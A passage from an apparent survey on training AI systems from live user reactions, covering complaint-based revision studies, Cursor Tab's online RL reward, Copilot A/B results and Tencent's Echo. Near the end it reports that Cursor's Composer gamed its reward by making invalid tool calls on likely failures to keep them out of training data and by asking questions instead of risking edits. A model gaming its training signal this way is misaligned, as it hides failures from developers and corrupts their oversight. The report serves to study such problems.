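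The third row is the same kind of control that mattered in the eBay study, with a model trained to copy a better system without using the feedback. This accounts for most of Mistral's improvement. Using the complaints helped further on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the user's wishes are already clear in WildBench's prompts, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows the prompts less closely.

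Some of the noise may have come from the method of finding feedback. Human annotators agreed well on which messages contained praise, complaints or neither, but GPT-4o-mini matched their labels only 55% of the time on full conversations.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was at fault. Choshen had earlier questioned whether rewards taught translation systems anything. The researchers first removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a remark that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. Then they asked two models to improve the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint.

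With real complaints, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time, compared with 70% without them. The smaller model improved from 26% to 53%. A model judge also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. But when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The figures for real complaints are less reliable than they look, because another model judged whether each problem was fixed. It checked the answer against the complaint, which favours revisions written to satisfy that complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is stronger for answers into which the researchers had inserted errors. There the kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to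 78% for the smaller one. Both experiments show that a model can use the information in complaints to revise an answer, but neither tested whether training on complaints improves later answers to other people.

Other researchers have reported gains from such training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used people's written feedback and conversation histories, and found improvements for individual users. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, and it left a continually updated chatbot for future work. Models often improve an answer after reading the user's reply, so *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the model to respond from the start more as it would have after seeing that reply. On WildChat, this improved standard benchmark scores without a reward model or preference labels.

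### Code that programmers accept and keep

Code editors have gone further with live training. Programmers accept or ignore suggestions as part of their work, and anyone who accepts bad code has to fix it later. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

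In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The training rule is a policy gradient, as in the Heidelberg translation experiments, so the data should come from the current model. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours per step.

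The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

GitHub achieved a similar change without using live reactions as a reward. It trained Copilot's edit-suggestion model on recorded editing sessions from volunteers within the company, and later used a language model to grade the output. GitHub also changed the model in response to developers' comments, for example by making it suggest edits less often after complaints about too many suggestions. To help decide which versions to release, it ran A/B tests measuring how often developers accepted or hid suggestions. The last column below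 multiplies the other two, assuming that each acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The table shows that a higher acceptance rate with fewer suggestions is not by itself evidence for live training. But the products and starting points differ, so we can't tell from the table which method is better.

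Tencent trains a code-suggestion model on the code that programmers finally keep. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever is then between the two as the correct answer. A language model shortens this to one reasonable suggestion, and filters remove errors, passwords and unusual edits such as large pasted blocks. The suggestion model then learns to imitate the result. This provides much more information than an acceptance or rejection, because the final code shows what the programmer wanted instead.

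Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not merely learned one company's habits. The model also wrote a larger share of all new code, up from 36.1% to 40.6% for outside users, so the gain didn't come just from making fewer suggestions. But the researchers kept improving their filters and the mix of examples during that time, so the internal figures don't isolate the effect of users' edits. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code people keep may be a quick fix.

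These results are consistent with the eBay study, in which words from shoppers' searches helped a little and star ratings did not help. They don't confirm it, because none of these companies reported training one version on behaviour and another on ratings of the same suggestions. Cursor and Tencent also did not report a control with shuffled reactions. Behaviour is not always the better signal. Bing's extra queries and ChatGPT's return visits were also behaviour, and both were misleading. Whether a programmer keeps suggested code is a more trustworthy signal because it concerns one particular suggestion and the programmer has to work with the consequences.

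Even so, a model can learn to game this feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes live training of Composer, a Cursor model for longer programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after testing it. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Latency, the delay before a response, also fell by 10.3%, which may itself have pleased users.

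Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. It calls tools, such as a program that reads files, and Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when unsure, but Composer couldn't finish the job if it kept asking questions. The engineers noticed that the editing rate was falling sharply and changed the reward.

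Cursor trains its models only partly on live reactions. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, the model has to restore a feature that another agent removed from a working program, and it succeeds if the program's own tests pass.
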